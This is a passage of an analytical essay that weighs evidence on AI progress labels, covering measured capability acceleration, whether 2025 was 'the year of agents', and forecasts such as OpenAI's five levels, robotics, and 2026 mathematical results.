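Some developers may have used reinforcement learning on checkable problems before they released models that visibly reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming for a model that doesn't visibly reason, which is what such training would produce. The idea was already public, since DeepSeek had described GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in February 2024. If this is right, "RLVR" is a better name for the change than "reasoning models", but the label should be dated to 2024 rather than 2025, where Karpathy and Raschka place it. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the model's training to settle the question.

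Better data is also a plausible cause of the first part of the acceleration, the faster progress in ordinary models. The dates fit Raschka's label for 2024, mid-training, which is mostly about training data. But better data is a poor explanation of the second part, because it can't account for Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring so much higher when it wrote out its steps than when it didn't.

It may also be that 2023 was unusually slow and 2024 was a return to normal. In the data behind the April 2024 break, the best score rose from 109.0 in December 2021, for Google's GLaM, to 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023. That is about 13 points a year, close to the pace after the break. On this reading, GPT-4 was far ahead of other models, the best score barely rose for a year while other companies caught up, and then progress resumed. The intervals for the oldest models are too wide to confirm this or rule it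 out (GLaM's runs from 89 to 116), and Epoch AI urges caution with scores from before 2023. A fit with two straight lines can't represent a fast period, a pause and another fast period, so it would show that history as a single acceleration.

The benchmarks may also be partly responsible for the apparent acceleration. If developers tuned their models more heavily to well-known tests from 2024, scores would rise faster than general ability. The time horizon isn't a fully separate check, because Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores account for 85% of the variation in its logarithm among models with both measurements. The two measures therefore share much of the same information and perhaps the same distortions. The ECI's S-shaped curve could also stretch the upper part of its scale, which would make steady progress look like acceleration. Progress on WeirdML follows a single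 steady line, as one would expect from either problem, but its short record makes this weak support.

These explanations could all be true. The written steps clearly improve test results, and the timing suggests that something else had begun to help a few months earlier.

### Whether 2026 brought another break

By the spring of 2026, some observers suspected a further acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd pointed out that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 and announced the much stronger Mythos two months after that. He thought it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun.

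The index had still not shown a clear second break by 1 September 2026. Epoch AI describes the frontier since September 2024 as advancing in a straight line. The latest record in that data, set by Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, was 162.5, close to the line's value of 162.0 for that day. The frontier's pace also barely changed, from 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) to 15.0 between GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

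Choosing different dates can produce a break in the same scores. If the first period ends with GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the rates are 12.8 and 18.2, an apparent speed-up of about 40%. GPT-5 Pro was a small advance just before a run of larger ones, so dividing the periods at its release makes the second look faster. If the second period continues to 13 August 2026, the release date of the newest models in the table, its rate falls to 14.4, because no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by then.

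METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, suggests the opposite. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and reviewing training data, computing power figures and unreleased models' scores. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

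The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The two results don't have to conflict, since METR saw models that Epoch AI couldn't test. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems) acknowledges that the public models alone could also fit a single step up at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer,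 unreleased models.

Anthropic was also catching up, which inflates its growth relative to the frontier's. In Epoch AI's public table, the company's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then 1.7 times as fast, by 22.4 points a year, until Claude Fable 5. Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind the leading model when it came out, and Fable 5 took the lead, so about a fifth of the later gain came from closing that gap. If the later period is extended to 13 August, the speed-up falls to 1.4 times, because Anthropic had set no new record by then.

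METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although it calls that share very uncertain. It is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. Researchers mostly use the models as assistants. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company as much.

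Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

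METR also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. A break in October 2025 would fit Benaich's theme of "AI building AI" for 2026, but so far the evidence for the break comes from one company and relies largely on that company's own index.

Public scores should provide a better test once Anthropic releases the newer models. Epoch AI's straight-line projection reaches about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for a record-setting model on that date. A score well above 176 would be hard to reconcile with a steady rise of 14 points a year since 2024.

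## Was 2025 the year of agents?

Test scores can show when models' abilities changed, but "the year of agents" is usually also a claim about products and their users. The label is a good test case because several prominent people applied it to 2025 in advance, and reviewers have since dated the same shift to two different years.

### Agents before 2025

The idea of a computer that acts on someone's behalf is much older than language models. Willison's collection of definitions of "agent" includes a 1984 interview with Steve Jobs. Jobs said that computers only respond to requests, and that the next stage would be "as if there's a little person inside that box". He expected such agents to start maturing in the late 1980s or early 1990s.

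In October 2025, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that researchers had repeatedly pursued agents too early. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.) From about 2013, many of them trained neural networks to play Atari games, which he now considers a misstep. He later tried to build an agent at OpenAI that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random until it earned a reward, and rewards came so rarely that it couldn't learn. He thinks the agent needed a language model, which would have given it some understanding of the pages before it started.

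Enthusiasm returned in the spring of 2023 with AutoGPT, a free program released about two weeks after GPT-4. The user typed in a goal, and the program prompted GPT-4 to split it into steps, carried out the first one, then sent back the result and prompted GPT-4 for the next step. This fits the definition of an agent as a language model using tools in a loop. More than 100,000 people starred the code on GitHub within about a month, but users found that it often repeated itself or lost track of the goal. Those failures are consistent with METR's estimate that GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, has a time horizon of only about seven minutes.

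In March 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Ng predicted that "agentic workflows" would drive massive progress that year. He meant fairly modest techniques, such as having a model plan, use tools and revise its own drafts. Willison was looking for products that did useful work, and he found few or none in 2024.

### The predictions for 2025

The best-known forecasts for 2025 came from companies that sell AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections*, a blog post from January 2025, that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and that they might materially change what companies produce. He worded this carefully, using "may" and "first", so one company with one useful agent would nearly be enough to make it true.

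OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, made a bolder prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos a couple of weeks later. According to The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025), he thought 2025 would be the year when ChatGPT went from a "super smart thing" to doing things in the real world, such as filling in online forms and booking restaurants. He later promised that OpenAI would manage this, "no question". The news site Axios shortened his remarks to "2025 is the year of AI agents."

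IBM's Maryam Ashoori also used the label. *AI agents in 2025*, an article by Belcic and Stryker for IBM's website, quotes her as saying that "2025 is going to be the year of the agent." Her evidence was a survey of 1,000 developers, 99% of whom were "exploring or developing" agents. But all 1,000 were already building AI applications for businesses, and "exploring" can mean very little. Ashoori also distinguished the agents then on sale, which were language models with basic planning and access to tools, from truly autonomous ones.

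By the end of the year, reviewers were judging stronger predictions than those Altman and Ashoori had made. Kell (2025) wrote in Fortune's *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?* that Altman had said agents would finally join the workforce. City AM's *2025 was set to be the year of AI agents* said he had predicted that they would "completely upturn the workplace". It also reported that 99% of IBM's developers were developing agents, without mentioning that the figure included developers who were only exploring them.

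The verdicts differ too. City AM rejected the label for 2025. Kell's headline uses it, although he reports that many organisations were still stuck in pilot projects. In January 2026, *AI agents*, an article Business Standard republished from The Conversation, stated that agents had "moved from theory to infrastructure" during 2025. Eleven months later, Shivam, writing in the same newspaper, placed that shift in 2026, as did a chief information officer quoted by IT Brew.

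Both Business Standard articles use travel booking as an example, which is close to what Weil promised in Davos. In December 2026, Shivam still described it as something an agent "could" do.

### Releases

The release dates favour 2025, at least for programmers.

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator, which clicks and types in a web browser |
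| February 2025 | Claude Code |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's Codex CLI, a rival to Claude Code; Google's Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's Codex cloud and Google's Jules, which work on code without supervision and hand back the result |
| Mid-2025 onward | Browsers that act for the user, including Perplexity's Comet, the Browser Company's Dia and OpenAI's Atlas |
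| October 2025 | Claude Code for web |
| May to September 2026 | Announcements of Google's Gemini Intelligence, Apple's Siri AI and Meta's Muse, which carry out tasks across a user's apps |

Willison notes that all the major laboratories released coding agents for the command line in 2025, and that several independent ones appeared. He had thought the command line, a text-only way of controlling a computer, might be too niche for a mainstream product. Companies also agreed on common standards. Anthropic and Google gave their standards to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source software, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up a foundation there for agent standards. Companies rarely give up control of a standard unless they expect customers to need products from several suppliers.

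Under a stricter reading of "released", in which agents must reach ordinary people through devices they already own, the year of agents is 2026 at the earliest, because Google, Apple and Meta announced theirs that year. Some of those products were still only planned. Shivam writes that Muse was "intended" to send emails and book travel, and that Apple's new Siri had come "closer to reality". A looser reading gives 2023, when AutoGPT and ChatGPT's code-running feature came out.

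A release also doesn't show that a product works. In March 2025, when companies were announcing agents almost daily, Fortune (2025) reported that customers were finding a gap between how agents were marketed and what they delivered.

### Longer software tasks

METR's time horizons are the best record of how agents' abilities changed during 2025, because METR gives different models the same tasks regardless of how their developers label them.

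| Model | Released | Time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | METR's table of January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | The same table |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | After METR's correction of March 2026 |

The figure for Opus 4.5 is higher than METR's first estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes because METR later revised its set of tasks. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 5.3 in nine months, doubling roughly every 16 weeks.

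The step to Opus 4.6 is harder to measure because METR's March correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates it. A full 20% reduction would put Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes. The horizon of Opus 4.6 was therefore between 2.3 and 2.8 times as long, a range that leaves out most of the uncertainty in the models' own scores.

Whether agents became capable in 2025 depends on how long a task they are expected to complete. If they must succeed at half of the tasks that take a person one hour, the date is February 2025. Raising the threshold to four hours, about half a working day, moves the date to November 2025, when coding agents also became reliable enough to change how some programmers worked. With a threshold of eight hours, a full working day, the date is February 2026. Requiring an 80% success rate would make all three dates later,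 because the tasks agents can complete at that rate are several times shorter.

None of this is much evidence that agents could handle Weil's restaurant bookings. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its 320-minute horizon for software would correspond to about three to eight minutes for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking.

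### Office work and freelance projects

OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark from September 2025, includes work such as legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing plans from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other professionals compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person in about 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

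By that measure, models caught up with professionals in the last months of 2025. But each GDPval task comes with instructions and background files, and the model only has to deliver one finished piece of work. An employee often has to work out what the client wants, ask for missing information and revise. OpenAI also designed the test and reported its own models' results.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, is closer to what people mean by hiring an agent. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had done for money, including animation, architecture and game development. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. The two benchmarks came out a month apart but would lead to opposite verdicts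 on 2025.

### How many organisations used agents

The most useful surveys of adoption come from the consulting firm McKinsey, because it asked about agents in two successive years. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported that 62% of respondents' organisations were at least experimenting with agents in mid-2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, this included 23% that were scaling an agent somewhere in the organisation and 39% that had begun to experiment. No more than 10% were scaling agents in any single function, such as IT or marketing.

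The next survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, August 2026), separated large organisations from smaller ones. The two surveys had different respondents, so the table gives both populations. The details come from McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* and two trade-press articles from IDM, *McKinsey* and *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
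|---|---|---|
| Dates | 25 June to 29 July | 4 May to 8 June |
| Respondents | 1,993 in 105 countries | 1,719 in 97 countries |
| Share from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue | 38% | 36% |
| Large organisations scaling agents | 27% | 40% |
| Large organisations with no agents | 30% | 27% |
| Smaller organisations scaling agents | 21% | 22% |
| Smaller organisations with no agents | 42% | 41% |

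The 13-point rise at large organisations is too big to be chance, since random variation in samples of this size would usually produce a difference of about five points. The share with no agents hardly fell, so most of the growth came from companies that had been trying agents out and then used them more widely. This fits the view of the reviewers who place the move from experiment to use in 2026, although the figures for smaller organisations barely changed.

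However, McKinsey's 2025 survey closed in July, before the coding agents improved in November, and the next one opened the following May. Large companies could have done much of their scaling in late 2025, but the surveys can't show when it happened. The overall percentages are also a poor guide to the typical company, because more than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and very few companies are that large.

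The wording of the question matters at least as much. Deloitte, another consulting firm, found in 2025 that 11% of organisations actively used agents in production and 30% were exploring them, according to Kell. McKinsey's 23% for the same year is about twice Deloitte's 11%, probably in part because a company can be "scaling" an agent it doesn't yet depend on. Michael Chui, who worked on both McKinsey surveys, told IT Brief UK in 2025 that the use of agents was "not yet widespread". McKinsey and Deloitte both advise companies on adopting AI, so they have some incentive to report that clients are interested but need help.

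### Revenue and tokens

Revenue is harder to misreport than a survey answer. Anthropic credited Claude Code with $1 billion in run-rate revenue by 2 December 2025, as Willison noted with surprise. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so Claude Code was bringing in about $83 million a month less than ten months after its release. In February 2026 Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at more than $2.5 billion.

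Even $83 million a month could come from a fairly small group of people. It would take about 420,000 customers paying $200 a month, or about 4.2 million paying $20. Some customers were companies that paid for what they used, so neither number is an estimate of the actual total, but Claude Code seems to have been a big business well before it was widely used.

Some companies also publish the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, reported in December 2025 that programming had grown from about 11% of its tokens early that year to more than half. Tokens overstate the number of users, though, because one programmer running several agents can use more tokens than a great many people asking a chatbot for recipes. Willison points out that a $200 subscription can be a substantial discount for people who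 give coding agents demanding tasks.

### Did agents change what companies produced?

Altman's prediction was about companies' output, which adoption and Anthropic's sales don't measure. The nearest indicator in the McKinsey surveys is earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT). In 2025, 39% of respondents said AI had at least some effect on their organisation's EBIT. In 2026, 37% did, although agents had spread at large companies in the meantime. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so the effect of agents alone can only be smaller.

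In the 2026 survey, 80% of employees said that AI had made them more productive. In 2025, 32% of that year's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but about half that share reported a reduction in 2026.

There is at least one large exception. City AM quotes Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as saying that he had reduced customer support from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because agents meant he needed fewer. If he is right, agents joined one company's workforce in 2025, and Altman's sentence is literally true. But Salesforce sells agents, so Benioff had a commercial reason to credit them.

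### Newport's case against 2025

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who wrote the New Yorker article, makes the strongest argument that the forecasts failed. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, he grants that agents had become very good at multistep programming problems. People reasonably expected this skill to carry over to other work, but in his view it didn't. No product did for other office jobs what Claude Code did for programming. His most memorable example is ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's general-purpose agent, which spent 14 minutes trying unsuccessfully to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website.

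The difference between programming and other work is real, and RLVR is a plausible cause because it needs results that a program can check. Nobody has an easy way to check whether an agent negotiated a good rent or planned a pleasant holiday.

However, Newport wrongly places Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent "in previous years", as reasons for optimism about 2025. Both came out in 2025, after Altman's post. (OpenAI had an older model called Codex, but it only completed code.) So the best working agents Newport names came out in the year he says agents failed to arrive. He also leaves out search, which Willison counts as the second kind of agent to succeed in 2025. Several companies offered "deep research" tools that spent 15 minutes or more gathering information for a report, and later in the year GPT-5 could do comparable work much faster.

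Newport quotes the critic Gary Marcus, who told him that language models would never be capable of what the companies had promised, and then writes that Karpathy "implicitly agreed". Karpathy did say that the industry had been over-predicting, but unlike Marcus, he considers the remaining problems difficult but solvable.

### Karpathy's decade

When Patel asked Karpathy why he spoke of a "decade of agents", Karpathy said he was reacting to people who had called 2025 the year of agents. He used Claude and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive. But he took "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern, and he said nobody would yet give agents an employee's job "because they just don't work". He said they lacked, among other things, general intelligence, the ability to use a computer properly, and continual learning, which would let them remember a fact after being told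 it once.

He had also tried agents on nanochat, his small chatbot built from scratch, and found them unhelpful overall. They were good at routine code, which is plentiful on the internet, but kept misreading his unusual code as the more common kind.

Karpathy says his ten-year estimate comes from watching people make predictions about AI for around 15 years and from an intuition about how long such problems take. "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me," he told Patel. The decade is also an advance label, but it is less testable than Weil's because nobody can call it wrong until the mid-2030s. It is also compatible with rapid progress along the way, and only four months later Karpathy wrote that coding agents basically worked.

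### Willison's reply

Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he heard Karpathy's interview. In a short response, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) wrote that Karpathy was using a different definition of agents. He agreed that agents that learn on the job and replace people were "definitely" not happening in 2025, but wrote that coding agents that were very good at running tools in a loop had already arrived.

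Willison spent much of 2025 looking for a definition of "agents". In May, he complained from Anthropic's developer conference that every talk used the word dozens of times before anyone defined it (Willison, 2025). Hannah Moran of Anthropic then described agents as models using tools in a loop. In September, he adopted a similar definition in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025).

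Willison's reply to Karpathy is convincing on their disagreement, because the two men agree on nearly every fact. But it settles less than it seems to, because the loop definition describes how the software works without setting a standard for how well it works. AutoGPT meets the definition, which alone would make 2023 the year of agents. Willison gets to 2025 by also requiring agents to do useful work, so he has to say how useful, for whom and how often.

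Karpathy's definition, by contrast, is too strict. An agent that could do an employee's job would be close to AGI, so by his definition no year could be "the year of agents" until nearly every other problem in AI had been solved. In the autumn of 2026, METR found that even researchers at Anthropic mostly used the models as assistants.

### Agent washing

A label's popularity can also add to the apparent evidence for it, because once customers want agents, companies have a reason to call their existing products agents. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner (2025) used the term "agent washing" for the practice of rebranding chatbots, AI assistants and older automation software as agents without giving them substantial new abilities. It estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of companies selling agents had real ones. If there were just 2,000 sellers, 130 would be 6.5% of them. Gartner's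 announcement doesn't name the 130 or explain how it tested them, so the number is better taken as an informed opinion than as a count.

Marina Danilevsky, an IBM specialist interviewed by Belcic and Stryker, had a similar complaint. Programmers have always written software that calls other software in a set order, and they call this orchestration. "You've renamed orchestration," she said, "but now it's called agents, because that's the cool word."

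Renaming affects surveys because respondents have to decide for themselves what counts. Suppose a share *t* of organisations really use agents, and a share *f* of the others believe they do because the word is on the box. The survey will then report

$$\text{reported use}=t+f(1-t)$$

If 10% of organisations use agents in both of two years, but *f*, the share of non-users who report using them, rises from 5% to 15% as vendors rename their products, reported use goes from 14.5% to 23.5%. Agents would seem to have spread quickly when only the product names had changed. McKinsey gives its respondents a definition, which requires a system to plan and carry out several steps by itself. This should reduce the problem but can't remove it, because a manager may know only what the salesperson said about the product.

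Some examples in the reviews are close to this boundary. Kell's article opens with Capital One's Chat Concierge, which answers car buyers' questions and books test drives. IT Brew's chief information officer includes "customer support chatbots" in his list of what companies are doing with agents in 2026. These products may well work as agents internally, but readers can't tell from the descriptions, and reviewers count them anyway.

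Counts of agents have the same weakness. Kell reports that the property firm JLL had 34 agents in discovery and development. Willison quotes Boris Mann, who compares having "11 AI agents" to having 11 spreadsheets or 11 browser tabs, because the number doesn't measure how much work gets done.

Forecasts also change with the wording. In June 2025 Gartner predicted that 33% of business software would include agentic AI by 2028. In August it predicted that 40% of business applications would have "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026 (Gartner, 2025). Gartner may have become much more optimistic in two months, but it's at least as likely that the second forecast was higher because task-specific agents are easier to supply. An IBM (2025) press release from June was headed "Businesses View AI Agents as Essential, Not Just Experimental", but its leading figure, an expected eightfold increase,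 was for workflows that use AI, only some of which involve agents.

According to Business Standard, the definition of "agent" changed in 2025 from the academic idea of a system that perceives, reasons and acts to Anthropic's idea of a language model that can use tools and act on its own. If so, some systems began to count as agents that year because the definition had changed.

Buyers' complaints are a partial check on whether the label reflects more than hype. Gartner (2025) found in October 2025 that 81% of marketing-technology leaders were trying out agents or had already introduced them. Of these, 45% said vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Hype alone can't easily explain both results, since people who only repeat the label have little reason to complain. Time horizons and the revenue of a named product are better checks, because calling a chatbot an agent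 changes neither.

### The verdict for each threshold

Programmers have a good case for calling 2025 the year of coding agents. The major laboratories released coding agents, which became able to do several hours' work, and customers paid a lot for one of them. For agents in general, the evidence suggests 2026 for large companies and no year yet for most smaller ones. The thresholds below are judgment calls, and the last column shows how much the conclusions depend on them.

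| Evidence | Threshold | Year met | If the threshold moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | All major laboratories offer a coding agent | 2025 | 2023 for a first product; 2026 at the earliest for agents from the main phone and app companies |
| Ability in software | Half of four-hour tasks | 2025 | Still 2025 for one-hour tasks; 2026 for eight-hour tasks |
| Ability in office work | As good as a professional's work in half of GDPval comparisons | 2025 | Not 2025 if clients must accept half of all freelance projects, since the best agent managed 2.5% that October |
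| Use at large organisations | One-third scaling agents | By mid-2026 | By mid-2025 for one-quarter; not by mid-2026 for one-half |
| Use at smaller organisations | One-third scaling agents | Not by mid-2026 | By mid-2025 for one-fifth |
| Revenue | $1 billion run rate for one coding agent | 2025 | 2026 for $2 billion |
| Effect on companies | Half of respondents see some effect of AI on profit | Not by mid-2026 | By mid-2025 for one-third; arguably 2025 if one company's support staff is enough |
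| Agents as employees | An agent can do an intern's job and learn from it | Not in 2025 | Around 2035 on Karpathy's guess; 2023 if any model using tools in a loop counts |

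## Forecasts made by adding the next label

Several people who expected agents in 2025 also named what would come after them. In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff five levels of progress towards AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them from a document that Bloomberg had reproduced. Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, put years on a similar series. Nvidia's Jensen Huang described four waves of AI at the CES trade show in January 2025, and Raschka added two future entries to his list of what developers focused on. Wu, You and Du (2025), three engineers at the University of Florida, went furthest in *AI Generations*, ending their sequence with machines that might be conscious.

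| Author | Label sequence | Years given for the future entries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, organizations | None |
| Huang, 2025 | Perception, generative, agentic and physical AI | None |
| Altman, 2025 | Agents, systems with novel insights, robots | 2026 and 2027 |
| Raschka, 2025 | RLVR extensions and more inference-time scaling, then continual learning | 2026 and 2027 |
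| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Information, agentic, physical and conscious AI | None |

The same word can mean different things in these lists. Wu and colleagues include AlphaGo (2016) among the pioneers of agentic AI, their second generation, but put GPT-3 (2020) in the phase when AI mostly processed information. Their generations overlap, as they acknowledge, so the order is not strictly chronological.

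### Why the next stage might follow from the last

The best argument for extending a sequence is that each stage supplies something the next one needs. RLVR, for example, can only improve a model on problems that the model already solves now and then. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

When *p* is one in 10,000, only 0.08% of groups contain a success, so training hardly ever produces a reward. When *p* is 5%, 34% of groups contain one. Pre-training on text moves a model from the first case towards the second. Karpathy's early web agent at OpenAI failed because it lacked this pre-training.

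Reasoning in turn helps agents recover from errors. Agents that can run programs can then test their own ideas, which is useful in research. RLVR may also be linked to continual learning, Raschka's entry for 2027. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that models forget less when they train on their own attempts, as in RLVR, than when they imitate data from elsewhere, which pulls them further from their original behaviour.

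Laboratories also plan in roughly this order. OpenAI was already working on level two when it described the level. Axios cites a Reuters report about a project called Strawberry, which was meant to reason, plan ahead and carry out "deep research". After OpenAI released o1-preview that September, Altman said level two had taken a while but would make level three possible relatively quickly. Quartz says OpenAI would reportedly share the levels with investors, so the list may also have influenced their investments.

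This is a good reason to take OpenAI's next step or two seriously. But the useful information is about projects that were already under way, and outsiders who had only the list of levels didn't have it. Prerequisites also don't determine what comes next. Agents need language models, but for the step after agents, Altman predicted new insights, Huang predicted robots and Raschka predicted continual learning.

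### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI's leaders told staff that their systems were at level one and "on the cusp" of level two. Axios was more cautious and placed human reasoning "somewhere on the horizon". OpenAI released o1-preview two months later.

Whether that counts as level two depends on the wording. The document reproduced by Bloomberg requires "human-level problem-solving". The version in Quartz is stricter, requiring the problem-solving ability of a person with a doctorate and no tools. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI reported a score of 73% for o1-preview and about 70% for experts with doctorates. OpenAI warned that the result didn't mean the model was better than such an expert in every respect. The prediction still deserves to count as a success, because it was specific about what would come next and that came quickly.

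Level three is harder to score because the description "systems that can take actions" fits both AutoGPT in 2023 and Claude Code in 2025. Quartz's version describes agents that act on a user's behalf for "several days", which nobody has shown they can do reliably. OpenAI estimated that its agents in October 2026 failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

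Level four, "AI that can aid in invention", is easier to meet than it sounds. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and improve programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. That is an aid to invention by most standards, and it came before agents could work unaided for several days. OpenAI's order is therefore wrong if level three is read strictly and level four loosely, though it is right if every level is read as loosely as possible.

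OpenAI gave no date for level five, AI that can do the work of an organisation. It can't be late.

### Robots and conscious machines

Huang's "physical AI" includes robots and self-driving cars. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so physical AI had a working product before most people had used generative AI. Nvidia sells chips for all four waves, so Huang benefits if customers prepare for the next one.

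Huang offered a rough standard when he said in January 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was just around the corner. A year later, he announced that it had arrived. ChatGPT is thought to have reached 100 million users in about two months, and no robot has spread like that. The better evidence from 2026 is about capability. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, which leaves about 40 mistakes in every 1,000 attempts.

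Altman wrote that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world". The prediction will need a tighter criterion by then, because General Motors had already installed a robot arm that handled hot metal castings in 1961. He presumably meant robots that can do many kinds of task without special programming. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called the prediction bold but had a reservation about the word "may".

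The economist Ege Erdil has made a more useful forecast for the same year. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises Erdil as expecting AIs that can control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. This could be checked by timing a robot as it folds shirts. In the same conversation, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They have seen the same stages so far but disagree by more than a decade about the next one.

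Nobody can score the last entry of Wu and colleagues, conscious AI, because it has no date and consciousness has no accepted test. They describe it as speculative and say that such systems might set their own goals and arrange their own training, which could at least be observed. None of the earlier generations obviously provides what consciousness would need.

### New insights in 2026

Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". Mathematics is a good place to test this forecast because people can establish whether a result is new and correct.

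Three announcements from the autumn of 2026 matter most. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for ordinary fluid motion can produce infinite values in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Alberto reports in *A Bad Day For Humans, a Worse Day For Humanity* that OpenAI said it used 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model. He also describes a bitter dispute with Anthropic over credit, including apparent accusations of stolen work.

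In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. Zvi mentions the release only in passing in *AI #190*. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing every step of a proof as code that a program can check. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

In November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem. Under the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a known set of exceptions. If they do, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as mathematicians have long assumed. The original proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

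A Lean proof is much better evidence than an announcement, because the checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they sound. It can still mislead if the formal statement differs subtly from the problem people care about, or if the proof rests on an extra assumption. Both flaws are easier to rule out for a famous problem than for an obscure one. Lean's main library already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so specialists can inspect a short definition and a list of assumptions without reading 76,000 lines.

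Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, requires publication, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians, so it can't recognise either result before late 2028.

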